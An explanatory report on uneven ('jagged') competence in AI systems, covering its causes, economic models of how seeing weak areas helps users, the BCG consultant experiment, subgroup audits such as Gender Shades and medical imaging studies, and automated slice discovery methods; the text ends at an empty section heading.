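# Uneven competence of AI systems across inputs: detecting, bounding and compensating for failures

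## What does it mean for an AI system to be unevenly competent?

Uneven competence is variation in an AI system's error rate from one kind of input to another. Some variation is normal in any system, but it has become a subject of study because people often would not guess where the errors occur. A system can handle a hard case and then fail on an easy one that looks much the same. Researchers and journalists usually call this unexpected variation jaggedness, or jagged intelligence. A weak area is a set of inputs on which the system's error rate is well above its average.

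A small experiment shows uneven competence. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid to put them in order. The model was a small GPT, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, and it learned from a million worked solutions of randomly scrambled boards. It solved all but two of 3,000 new boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from finished, it made a few moves and then failed by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already in order, where it should have stopped. The model gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

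Large commercial models are also unevenly competent, though in a less regular pattern. In one set of four closely related spatial questions from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), 15 of 18 current models failed the same question and mostly passed the other three.

### One average, many profiles

A system's overall error rate is the share of all cases that it gets wrong. Its error rate within a subset, such as X-rays of children or letters in Portuguese, is the share of cases in that subset that it gets wrong. If the subsets cover all the cases without overlapping, the overall rate is the average of the subset rates, weighted by subset size. Knowing the overall rate is not enough to work out the subset rates.

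A system that gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong is 95% accurate, however those errors are distributed. It may err on about 5% of every kind of case. It may instead err on 1% of one group of 900 cases and 41% of the other 100. It could even get every case right in a group of 950 and every case wrong in the remaining 50. A buyer who sees only the accuracy figure cannot tell which of these systems they would be getting.

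OpenAI measured how far coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming work on their own) speed up its research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research jobs of two to four hours. That figure includes success rates of 79% on checking training runs and only 25% on complex coding for inference, the software that runs a finished model. A manager who expected the agents to complete about half of each would misjudge both kinds of work. OpenAI also uses the term "jagged frontier", which ends the full title of its *Research acceleration* (2026).

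The average also depends on the mix of cases. Only about one random 15-puzzle board in three million is within 20 moves of its solution, so Bhatia's 3,000 test boards had roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of including one. The 99.9% score was correct, but it gave no information about these easy boards. Someone who used the same program to finish nearly solved puzzles would see a very different error rate. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases in a system's training or testing and the cases it handles in use.

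### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged"

Researchers noticed uneven competence in computers before language models existed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that high-level reasoning requires relatively little computation, while low-level perception, which people manage without effort, requires a great deal. This became known as Moravec's paradox. The current term, "jagged", goes back to Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who described a "jagged technological frontier" in 2023 after a field experiment with consultants. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence" in July 2024.

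The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to guide, calls the capabilities of general-purpose AI "jagged" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Systems struggle, for example, to count the objects in an image and to recover from basic errors in long pieces of work. Competence can also vary between populations of users. In one study the report cites, AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. An average over mostly American questions would hide this weakness.

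The weak areas change as models improve. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 paper, tried Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5.2 in autumn 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) argued that the model's jaggedness had moved from simple errors to taste and judgment. Mollick had asked it to turn the poet W. H. Auden's famously hard 1941 literature course into an engaging website. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each fault within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but flagged none itself. This is one expert user's impression, and the same model still gets some simple questions about pictures wrong in Kelly and colleagues' test.

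People are unevenly competent too; an excellent surgeon can be a terrible cook. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, accounts for this in its definition of jaggedness. It compares a model with the typical performance of a human population on each task, and counts the model as jagged only to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. A model that is weak exactly where people are weak therefore counts as smooth, as does one that beats people by the same margin on every task.

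Human ability is a useful yardstick because, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, one kind of skill in a person often predicts similar skills, and in AI it does not. Anyone who can write professional software can also trace a tangled loop in a drawing, so nobody thinks to check, but a model does need to be checked. Claude Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model with a strong record in reasoning and coding, solved 3.5% of the 85 visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), while three human participants averaged 96.1%.

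Comparing a model with humans can miss some harms, though. If a model and the clinicians who work with it misread the same blurred X-rays, the model's performance is not jagged on the definition that Morris and colleagues use, but the patients still get the wrong diagnosis. The plain definition, variation in the error rate with no human reference, covers that case. The human profile matters for the narrower question of whether people anticipate the error.

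### Where unevenness comes from

Patchy training data is the best understood cause. Bhatia's boards were random, and random boards are almost always well scrambled, so the training data held a million games that ended at the solution but hardly any that began near it. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue more generally in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that progress concentrates where training data and evaluation metrics are rich and stalls where they are thin. They asked three leading models of late 2025 to write a web application for practising chess endgames with a checkmate in one move. The models could write competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but most often filled it with illegal positions. Mineault and colleagues hypothesise that the missing skill is monitoring one's own work, which people do in their heads and which therefore leaves few traces in the text models learn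 from. They propose collecting new kinds of data to supply it.

A second cause may be what developers reward in training. Much recent training uses tasks whose results a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass tests. Skills that a computer can't check get less of this training. Morris and colleagues suggest that such training may increase jaggedness and propose that developers measure this, but they report no result.

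The third cause is that a network can hold information it needs and fail to use it. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) compares asking whether to walk or drive to a coffee shop 100 metres away with asking the same about a car wash. The right answer for the car wash is to drive, since the car must come along, yet six of the seven models tested favoured walking under all six phrasings of the question. The words "car wash" pushed all seven models toward driving by a roughly constant amount, but in six of them the short distance had a stronger effect.

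Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 questions with hidden obstacles of this kind. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. When the researchers took cases where a model had accepted an impossible plan and asked again without the distracting task, they could often get the model to state the fact its first answer had ignored. They had selected questions that made models fail, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use.

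It is hard to go further in a large model because nobody can list the intermediate quantities that a good answer requires. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) avoids this problem with an artificial two-layer task. A network reads a series of boards, each with four records, and each record puts a weight into one of five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weights in each slot, and the upper layer is a forecast. The total in slot 1 determines whether a board's category is low, neutral or high. A high board switches a hidden mode on, a low board switches it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The mode sets the odds for the category of the next board.

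Tsiokos trained small networks on the forecast alone, then used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a quantity from a network's internal state, to look for the totals inside them. The probe recovered the slot-1 total, which is needed for the forecast, on 97–98% of boards. It recovered each of the other four totals on only 5–10%, down from 24–37% before training. So the networks had learned the totals unevenly, depending on whether the forecast required them.

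The networks were also uneven on the forecast. Their average error was less than a thirtieth of the pass mark Tsiokos had set beforehand. But on the worst of 576 specially constructed histories, the predicted odds were about as far off as if the network had taken the mode to be on when it was off. In a separate check of every possible board, three later networks put 473 boards in the wrong category, and 433 of these were right around the cutoffs between low, neutral and high.

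Other networks learned to output the totals as well as the forecast, but with no link from the totals to the forecast. They got most totals right and still misread hundreds of boards. In most of those misreadings, the network's totals had put slot 1 in the correct category. When Tsiokos connected the totals to the forecast and changed nothing else, misreadings fell by a factor of 1.3 to 17. This is direct evidence that a network can compute a quantity and fail to use it, and that this failure causes errors.

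The evidence also comes from very small networks of about 40,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), with three training runs per condition. No connected network passed every test. Tsiokos diagnosed 42 failures on particular histories, and 19 of them remained unexplained. The car-wash answers look like the same fault on a larger scale, but nobody has shown that they are.

### The claim and its two halves

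Some unevenness will remain as long as causes like these do, so the practical question is what people can do about it. Mineault and colleagues write that the goal is to make failures detectable as well as rarer. This report tests a stronger version of that idea, which is that uneven competence is a harm only where weak areas cannot be detected, bounded, evaluated or compensated for.

The four verbs stand for four safeguards. Picture a machine in a post office that reads handwritten addresses.

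- To detect is to flag a case that the system may get wrong. The machine marks an envelope with a smudged postcode.
- To bound is to limit the error rate. The post office adjusts the machine until no more than one letter in a thousand goes to the wrong town.
- To evaluate is to find weak areas by testing. Staff run separate batches through the machine, such as children's handwriting or foreign addresses, and count the errors in each.
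- To compensate is to hand a case over or to restrict use. A clerk reads the envelopes that the machine rejects, or the manager lets the machine handle printed labels only.

Detection usually relies on a confidence score, a number attached to each answer that is meant to rise with the chance that the answer is right. It doesn't always do so, as the 97% on the wrong puzzle moves shows. If the score is low, the machine can decline to read the envelope, which is called abstention. The clerk is the fallback, meaning the person, system or procedure that takes a case the AI system does not handle. Distribution shift happens every December, when the mail includes more glitter-pen writing and children's greeting cards, and the error rate that staff measured in June may no longer hold.

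The version of the claim worth testing is that the four safeguards together stop errors in weak areas from doing damage. Taken literally, the "or" in the claim makes any one of them sufficient, which is too generous. If a post office's tests show that its machine misreads Portuguese addresses, but the post office does nothing about it, those letters still go astray. Likewise, flagging an envelope does little good if no clerk looks at the flagged pile.

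One half of the claim is that working safeguards remove the harm. A counterexample would be a weak area that staff have found, measured and handed to a competent fallback, but that still leaves someone worse off. For example, if the letters the clerk sorts go out a day late, people with shaky handwriting get a slower postal service, even though every letter reaches the right address.

The other half, that missing safeguards always produce harm, is false. The word "only" does not imply it, just as "only members may enter" does not promise that every member will get in. But it is easy to make that inference and treat every unexamined weak area as damage already done. Bhatia's program is a trivial counterexample. Its confidence gave no warning and its average score hid the weak area, yet nobody was hurt, because nothing depends on a tile puzzle. An error can do harm only if someone relies on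 the answer, and error rates don't measure how many people do.

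## Why does it matter whether weak areas can be seen?

Suppose two systems each make 100 errors in 1,000 cases. System A errs on 10% of every kind of case. System B errs on half of 200 cases and never on the other 800. If people accept every answer, the two systems do equal damage.

If someone can flag B's 200 weak cases and send them to a person who errs 5% of the time, the person makes 10 errors, B makes none on the rest, and the total falls from 100 to 10. The same person can do much less for A. Whichever 200 of A's cases the person takes, the person makes 10 errors on them and A makes 80 on the others, for a total of 90. B's unevenness is now an advantage, because all its errors fall within a group of cases that someone can identify.

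The advantage shrinks if the flags miss cases. If they catch only 140 of the 200, the person makes 7 errors on those and B makes 30 on the other 60, for a total of 37.

These sums treat every error as equally bad, assume there are no false alarms and ignore the person's time. False alarms add few errors if most flags are right. Adding 60 false alarms to the 140 correct flags raises the total from 37 errors to 40, because the person gets three cases wrong that B would have got right. If the 200 flags were placed at random, B would average 90 errors, the same as A.

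Counting the person's pay doesn't change the ranking either. Handing over B's 200 weak cases prevents 90 errors, so it is worthwhile as long as each handover costs less than 45% of what an error costs. Handing over 200 of A's cases prevents only 10 errors, which lowers that limit to 5%.

The assumption that all errors are equally harmful matters more. Suppose an error on one of the 200 cases does ten times as much damage as an error elsewhere. Without a safeguard, A then does 280 units of damage and B does 1,000. Perfect flags reduce B's total to 100, but flags that catch only 140 of the 200 cases reduce it to 370, which is worse than A without a safeguard.

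### A bridge with uneven spans

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans works out more generally what a user gains from seeing where a system is reliable. His model places all possible tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. The system knows the right answer at scattered "knowledge points" and estimates answers between them by drawing a straight line from each known answer to the next.

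In this model, the true answers vary like a random walk between knowledge points, so the estimate gets worse with distance from the nearest one. In a gap of length X, the expected squared error at a distance s from one end is s(X − s)/X. The error is zero at the knowledge points and rises to a quarter of the gap's length in the middle, so the weak areas are the middles of long gaps. The average error over a gap is a sixth of its length.

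Gans illustrates the consequences with a bridge whose pylons are the knowledge points and whose planks sag more on longer spans. The spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, so they average 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who needs spans under 6 metres should stay off the bridge, even though an engineer could truthfully report an average of 5. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Long gaps take up more of the line, so a task that lands at random is more likely to land in one.

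The same thing happens when the knowledge points fall at random, with an average of λ points per unit of length. The average gap is then 1/λ. But from any task, the nearest point is on average 1/λ away on each side, so the gap around the task averages 2/λ. The average error a user meets is a sixth of that, or 1/(3λ), which is twice the error calculated from the average gap.

The user then has to decide whether to rely on the system. In Gans's model, using it on a task is worth 1 − error/q, where q is the user's tolerance for error. A perfect answer is therefore worth 1, and not using the system is worth 0. Tolerance is high for someone drafting a party invitation and low for someone calculating a drug dose.

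A user who cannot see local reliability has to use the system for every task or for none. Using it for every task is worth 1 − 1/R on average, where R = 3λq is the user's tolerance divided by the average error. This value is zero or more only when R is at least 1, so the rule is to adopt the system if its average error is within tolerance.

A user who can see the error on each task relies on the system where the error is at most q and declines to use it elsewhere. Declining is worth 0, so no task leaves this user worse off. Some tasks always lie close enough to a knowledge point to be worth more than 0, so this user gains at any R above 0, even where the blind user should not use the system. Gans's formulas give the following average values per task.

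| R | User who cannot see local reliability | User who can see it | Gain from seeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (does without the system) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Being able to see a system's weak areas helps most when the system is almost good enough to use without knowing where they are. It helps less when the system is much weaker, because there are few good answers to pick out, or much stronger, because there are few bad answers to avoid.

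### More pylons, or better-placed ones

In this model, scaling (building larger systems with more data and computing power) adds knowledge points. If the bridge gets twice as many pylons, its spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres. The average span halves to 2.5 metres and the walker's average halves to 3.4, but the walker still spends 80% of the walk on the long spans. Scaling also leaves relative unevenness unchanged when the points are placed randomly, because the standard deviation of the gaps equals their mean at any density.

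Relative unevenness isn't necessarily harmful, though. The walker who needed spans under 6 metres can now cross safely. The result also depends on new points landing in the same random pattern as the old ones, but developers can aim for the gaps instead.

Gans shows that the average error depends on the density of the points and on how much the gaps between them vary, and that perfectly even spacing halves it without adding any points. The best place for one extra pylon is the middle of the longest span. On a stretch with one 2-metre span and one 8-metre span, a pylon there leaves spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres, and the walker's average span drops from 6.8 metres to 3.6. A pylon in the middle of the short span only reduces it to 6.6. A test that takes one question from each span and averages the results would rate the two improvements equally, since both divide the same 10 metres into three spans.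 A developer judged on that test has no particular reason to fix the worst gap.

When a system's competence is more even, seeing its weak areas is also less valuable, because there are fewer of them to avoid. A developer can therefore reduce the harm either by fixing weak areas or by revealing them.

### Noisy signals and slow learning

Nobody sees local reliability perfectly. Gans sketches a version in which the user sees the error on each task plus some random noise. The user does about as well as one who sees everything when the noise is small, but is effectively blind again when it is large. Gans does not work out how fast the gain disappears as the noise increases.

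The sketch also assumes that users know how noisy their signal is. Confidence scores are imperfect, and someone who trusts a misleading one can do worse than someone with no signal. If all 200 flags in the earlier example were on cases that B gets right, total errors would rise from 100 to 110.

Without a signal of where the system is reliable, users can gradually learn this by trying it on various tasks and checking the answers. How quickly they learn depends on how many ways tasks can differ and how abruptly reliability changes between similar ones. Gans derives a limit on the uncertainty that remains if users always test the task they know least about. When reliability is about as erratic as a random walk, halving this limit takes four times as many checks if tasks differ in only one respect, and about a thousand times as many if they differ in nine. People with a narrow job and fixed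 templates can therefore learn where the system works fairly fast, while people with open-ended work may never finish.

The formula gives an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty, so it guarantees a minimum pace of learning but doesn't rule out a faster one. Gans overstates this result by calling it a speed limit on mastery.

Caution slows the learning further, because users who rely on the system only where they believe it is safe get no information about how it performs elsewhere. If a new version repairs an area they avoid, they won't find out. Gans calls this the abstention trap. Avoiding weak areas therefore has a long-run downside even if each refusal has none.

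### Whose tasks?

The inspection paradox requires tasks to be spread evenly along the line, but real tasks are not. People may often bring a system common tasks that were also common in its training data, in which case they will meet fewer gaps than the model predicts.

The revised version of *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, addresses this by making the effect conditional. In the paper's model, an organisation chooses a system by its score on a public benchmark, then uses it on its own mix of tasks. The organisation's losses exceed those on the benchmark exactly when it uses the system most for the tasks the system handles worst. If it mostly uses the system for tasks the system handles well, its losses are lower than on the benchmark.

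System B's overall error rate is 10% because a fifth of the test cases fall in its weak areas. A buyer with no such cases would see no errors, while a buyer for whom they make up half the work would see an error rate of 25%. The revised paper therefore covers whether an organisation should audit its own task mix before committing and when it should verify outputs afterwards. It also argues that providers should report performance by task category so that buyers can reweight the results. This makes evaluation more central than in the January version, where the main remedy was a signal on each task.

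### When declining is not free

The result that a user who can see the weak areas always gains depends on setting the value of declining a case to 0. That zero represents what the user would have done without the system, so this assumes that the old way of working is still available and as good as before, which is often false. Declined cases may be delayed, like the post office's rejected letters, and an employer who has let the clerks go can't return to the old way of working.

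Gans's formulas give a rough estimate of this effect. At R = 0.5, a user who can see the system's weak areas declines about two-thirds of all tasks and gains 0.18 per task on average. If each declined task leaves the user 0.3 worse off than if the system had never existed, the whole gain disappears, even when the user accepts somewhat worse answers to avoid declining.

Gans also considers the case where workers must spend resources to check how reliable the system is on each task. According to the table, checking every task is worth up to 0.34 per task at R = 1 but only 0.05 at R = 2. Requiring people to review every output could therefore be worthwhile for a mediocre system but waste time once the system improves.

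The other major assumption is that the user who decides whether to rely on the system also bears the consequences of its errors. Gans relaxes this assumption by considering a worker who saves effort by delegating while the employer pays for the mistakes. If the effort of doing a task by hand is valued at 0.25, the worker will delegate blindly once R reaches 0.8, although the employer loses money until R reaches 1. Gans notes that if others bear the consequences of errors, providers may work on improving headline averages and neglect the worst areas.

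This is a more serious problem for the claim than noisy signals are. Showing someone a weak area helps only if they have a reason to act on it. An average gain also doesn't show who still gets the wrong answers. If B's 200 weak cases all came from one group of people, that group would bear all 10 remaining errors.

Gans also lets losses grow faster than the error. Users with a lot at stake may then prefer a more even system to one with a better average, much as A beat the partly flagged B when errors in the weak area caused large losses. None of this is fitted to data from real systems, so values such as 0.34 are only illustrative.

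### Consultants at the boundary

The best-known evidence on how people cope with weak areas they can't see comes from the 2023 "jagged frontier" experiment. Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran it with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's individual consultants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* first circulated in September 2023 and appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026. Harvard Business School (2026) marked its publication with a look back at the findings.

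The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to one of two kinds of work. Within each kind, a control group worked without AI, a second group had GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, and a third had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it. Bonuses depended partly on the quality of the work.

Half of the consultants developed a new shoe through 18 tasks, which ranged from listing ideas to writing a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 could do such tasks well. On average, the consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it and worked 25.1% faster. Human graders scored their answers over 30% higher.

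The other half advised a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that seemed to contain everything they needed and interviews with company insiders. The interviews contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given all the material. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants got the answer right. With AI, 70.6% did, and with both AI and the training, 60% did.

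The consultants were free to ignore GPT-4, and those who did could have expected to do as well as the control group. Ignoring it had about as little downside as declining AI does in Gans's model, yet many still followed its wrong answer. A review of research on AI and employment concludes that even experienced professionals often failed to recognise when AI was likely to mislead them (*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, 2025).

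That reading is reasonable, but some people in the groups with AI may instead have suspected a problem and not wanted to do the extra work, like the worker in Gans's model who delegates to save effort. These groups spent 18% and 30% less time on the case than the control group, and they could move on as soon as they had finished. The training result is also less certain than the others, because the difference between the two AI groups was significant only at the 10% level.

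The errors were hard to spot in the written recommendations. Graders who did not know the right answer rated the AI users' recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong. Among consultants who got the answer wrong, those with AI scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher on a ten-point scale than those without. A manager who judged the advice by how well it was argued would have been more likely to accept a wrong answer from a consultant with AI.

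The experiment had only one task outside the frontier, and the researchers designed it so that GPT-4 would fail. It therefore shows what can happen when professionals meet a hidden weak area, but not how often they meet one. It also doesn't show what AI can do now. An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 completes 80% of the consulting tasks in *Best AI models for management consulting agents*, a ranking by Mercor, which sells its own expertise. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of the evidence, finds that leading systems have passed human expert baselines on a broad range of well-specified tasks, but it still counts calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, among the measurable human advantages.

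*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to uneven systems. The study showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed once, three times or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

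The average bid fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as failures increased. Bids did not differ significantly between people who saw failures on easy diagrams (23 cents on average) and those who saw failures on hard ones (25 cents). Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more. But equal bids are sensible if the tool is right equally often in both cases, just as a blind user has no reason to prefer A to B.

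The diagrams also came in rough order of difficulty, so the pattern of failures was easy to spot, and participants saw a summary before they bid. Weak areas in ordinary use are harder to learn. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had watched an AI system do one task often could not predict from that how it would do on another.

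## How are weak areas found, and how uneven are current systems?

Everyday use reveals a system's weak areas slowly, so developers and auditors test for them. The basic method is evaluation across subpopulations. An auditor takes test cases with known answers, labels each with attributes that might matter, such as a patient's age or a letter's language, and groups the cases by those labels. The auditor then counts the errors in each group and reports the worst group's result alongside the average.

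Researchers often state the result as worst-group accuracy, the share of cases in the worst group that the system gets right. The system described earlier, which erred on 1% of 900 cases and 41% of another 100, has an average accuracy of 95% but a worst-group accuracy of 59%. Some training methods aim to raise worst-group accuracy directly. But the figure always depends on how the auditor groups the cases. If the auditor had split the same 1,000 cases by an attribute unrelated to the errors, every group would have had an accuracy of about 95%.

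### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of this kind, tested three commercial programs that label the person in a photograph as male or female. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The test sets available at the time were poorly suited to the audit. One US government benchmark had photographs of 500 people, only 22 of whom (4.4%) were darker-skinned women.

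Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries where women held a large share of the seats and where skin tones lay towards opposite ends of the range. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the analysis counted the lower three points as lighter and the upper three as darker. These were the error rates:

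| Program | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Splitting the results by one attribute at a time would have understated the problem. Microsoft's program misclassified 10.7% of all women and 12.9% of all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% of darker-skinned women. This group made up 21% of the test set and accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors, depending on the program.

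The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained the gap in error rates. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru tested this using only the South African portraits, which were about as sharp as the European ones and had the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this group and nobody else. Photo quality therefore does not fully explain the gap, though the cause may be something correlated with skin colour, such as face shapes that were rare in the training data.

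According to *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), this audit also informed campaigns that led to fundamental changes in how developers assemble face datasets.

### Groups hidden inside a label

Buolamwini and Gebru knew which groups they wanted to compare, but in medical imaging the important groups often have no label. A dataset's "lung cancer" label, for example, may cover several kinds of tumour that look quite different on a scan. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call these unrecognised subsets "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019).

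Their main example is a model that detects collapsed lungs in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. In the test set, 80% of collapsed lungs had a drain.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues scored the model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It had apparently learned to recognise the drains used to treat collapsed lungs as well as the condition itself. It is therefore least reliable for untreated patients, for whom a collapsed lung can be fatal and a correct reading would be most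 useful.

A hidden weak area can also be fairly harmless. On a set of bone X-rays labeled only "normal" or "abnormal", another model had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this gap matters to patients, because such disease is rarely urgent or surprising. A rare group is not always a weak area, either. Only 11% of the bone X-rays showed surgical hardware such as screws, but the model's AUC on them was 0.98.

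One way to find hidden groups is to have experts list the important subtypes in advance and label the test set by subtype. A radiologist did this for a hip-fracture model that caught 98.1% of fractures overall, and found that it caught only 90.0% of the subtle ones. This method misses any subtype the experts leave out, and a new treatment that looks unfamiliar on a scan can make the list out of date.

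An auditor can instead start from the errors and look for what they have in common, as the radiologist did with the drains. This takes less labour and can reveal groups that nobody expected. However, the auditor has to recognise the pattern, and a rare group may produce too few errors to form one.

The third option is to let software sort the cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple clustering algorithm on the X-rays of collapsed lungs. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of the X-rays showed a drain, against 84% in the cluster with few, so a person comparing the two would probably have spotted the difference. On the bone X-rays, the same algorithm barely separated the cases with surgical hardware, which made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

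### What recent audits find

Audits of current language models still find large gaps between groups, and some of the largest involve language. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a test of commonsense reasoning in standard Slovenian and in the dialect of Cerkno, a small town. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 99.8% in the standard language and 88.6% in the dialect. Mistral Medium 3.1 and Llama 3.3 scored 90.0% and 87.0% in the standard language, but only 53.2% and 53.6% in the dialect. Each question has two possible answers, so the last two models did little better than chance in the dialect.

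These gaps also change how the models compare. Mistral's model scores about 10 points below GPT-5 in the standard language but 35 points below it in the Cerkno dialect. On a set of seven Arabic benchmarks, LLM-X, a regional model from Arabic.ai, came first with an average of 0.86, compared with 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.81 for GPT-5.1.

The groups don't have to be groups of people. Stanford HAI also reports a test in which models handled false statements well when another person believed them, but much worse when the user did. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90% to 14.4%. Both are older models, and newer ones may do better. But an audit that split its cases only by the user's age, sex or language would have missed this weakness.

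Medical audits keep finding that systems are weak on serious conditions. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Vieira and colleagues in which skin-lesion classifiers consistently did worse on melanoma, a dangerous cancer that makes up a minority of cases in the standard test sets.

Outsiders have to do much of this work. Stanford HAI finds that almost all leading developers publish scores on capability tests, but few publish results on responsible AI benchmarks, which include tests of fairness between groups.

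### Automated slice discovery

Researchers have built software to search for weak areas when nobody has labelled the groups. They call a group of cases that share an attribute a slice, and the search slice discovery. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, set out a method with three steps:

1. Embed the cases. A separate neural network turns each test case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases get similar numbers. Domino uses a network that does the same for text, which allows it to compare pictures with phrases.
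2. Cluster them. An algorithm groups cases that lie close together and on which the model makes similar mistakes.
3. Describe each cluster. The software looks for phrases whose embeddings lie near the cluster. For a model that wrongly reports birds, the description might be "a photo of a sky".

To see how well this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test situations from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each had at least one known slice on which a model did badly. Some slices were rare in the training data, some had many wrong labels, and in others the model could rely on a misleading clue, like the chest drain. Domino found only 36% of the slices, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

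The opposite error is to report a weak area that doesn't exist. Johnson and colleagues measured how often this happens, using a model that detects objects in photographs. They prepared 60 sets of 20 photos. Domino produced a third of the sets, a rival tool called PlaneSpot produced another third, and the rest were random samples of the model's errors. Fifteen computer science students looked at the photos and wrote down what kind of picture they thought the model was bad at, giving three guesses per set. The researchers then found new photos that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. A guess counted as correct if accuracy on those photos was at least 20 percentage points below the model's accuracy on that type of object.

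Of the 136 guesses they could test, 51% were correct. The figure was 73% for sets from Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. So Domino helped, but about a quarter of the weak areas people inferred from its sets were not real, at least by this strict standard.

People can't easily tell which suggested weak areas are real by looking at the photos. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos in a set, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for both tools overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the tools look for errors. Suppose a model misses the broccoli in 12 of 200 photos of broccoli on pizza. If a tool puts those 12 in one set, viewers would probably conclude that the model can't handle broccoli on pizza, although it got the other 188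 right. Viewers also disagreed about what the photos showed, with all three students giving the same description for only a quarter of the sets from the two tools.

A slice is therefore a hypothesis, and someone has to test it on new cases before spending money on a repair. Newer methods haven't removed this step. The CB-SLICE method of Konforti and colleagues works on models that first predict human-understandable concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then base their answer on those predictions. It groups errors by the concepts the model got wrong, so the explanation comes from the model itself rather than a second network. It recovers known biases better than earlier methods on several benchmarks. But it groups only errors, so someone still has to count how many similar cases the model got right.

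It is also unclear how well these results carry over to other tasks. *GH-ESD* (2025), a paper on slice discovery for tasks such as locating objects, notes that existing benchmarks mostly cover whole-image classification with simplified misleading clues. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tests a method in which an algorithm selects errors and a person judges whether they belong together. On several slices of a toxic-comment detection task, the method sorted errors with competitive accuracy using only 2–10% of the available labels. This saves labour, but people had already defined the slices used in the test.

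### Too few cases per group

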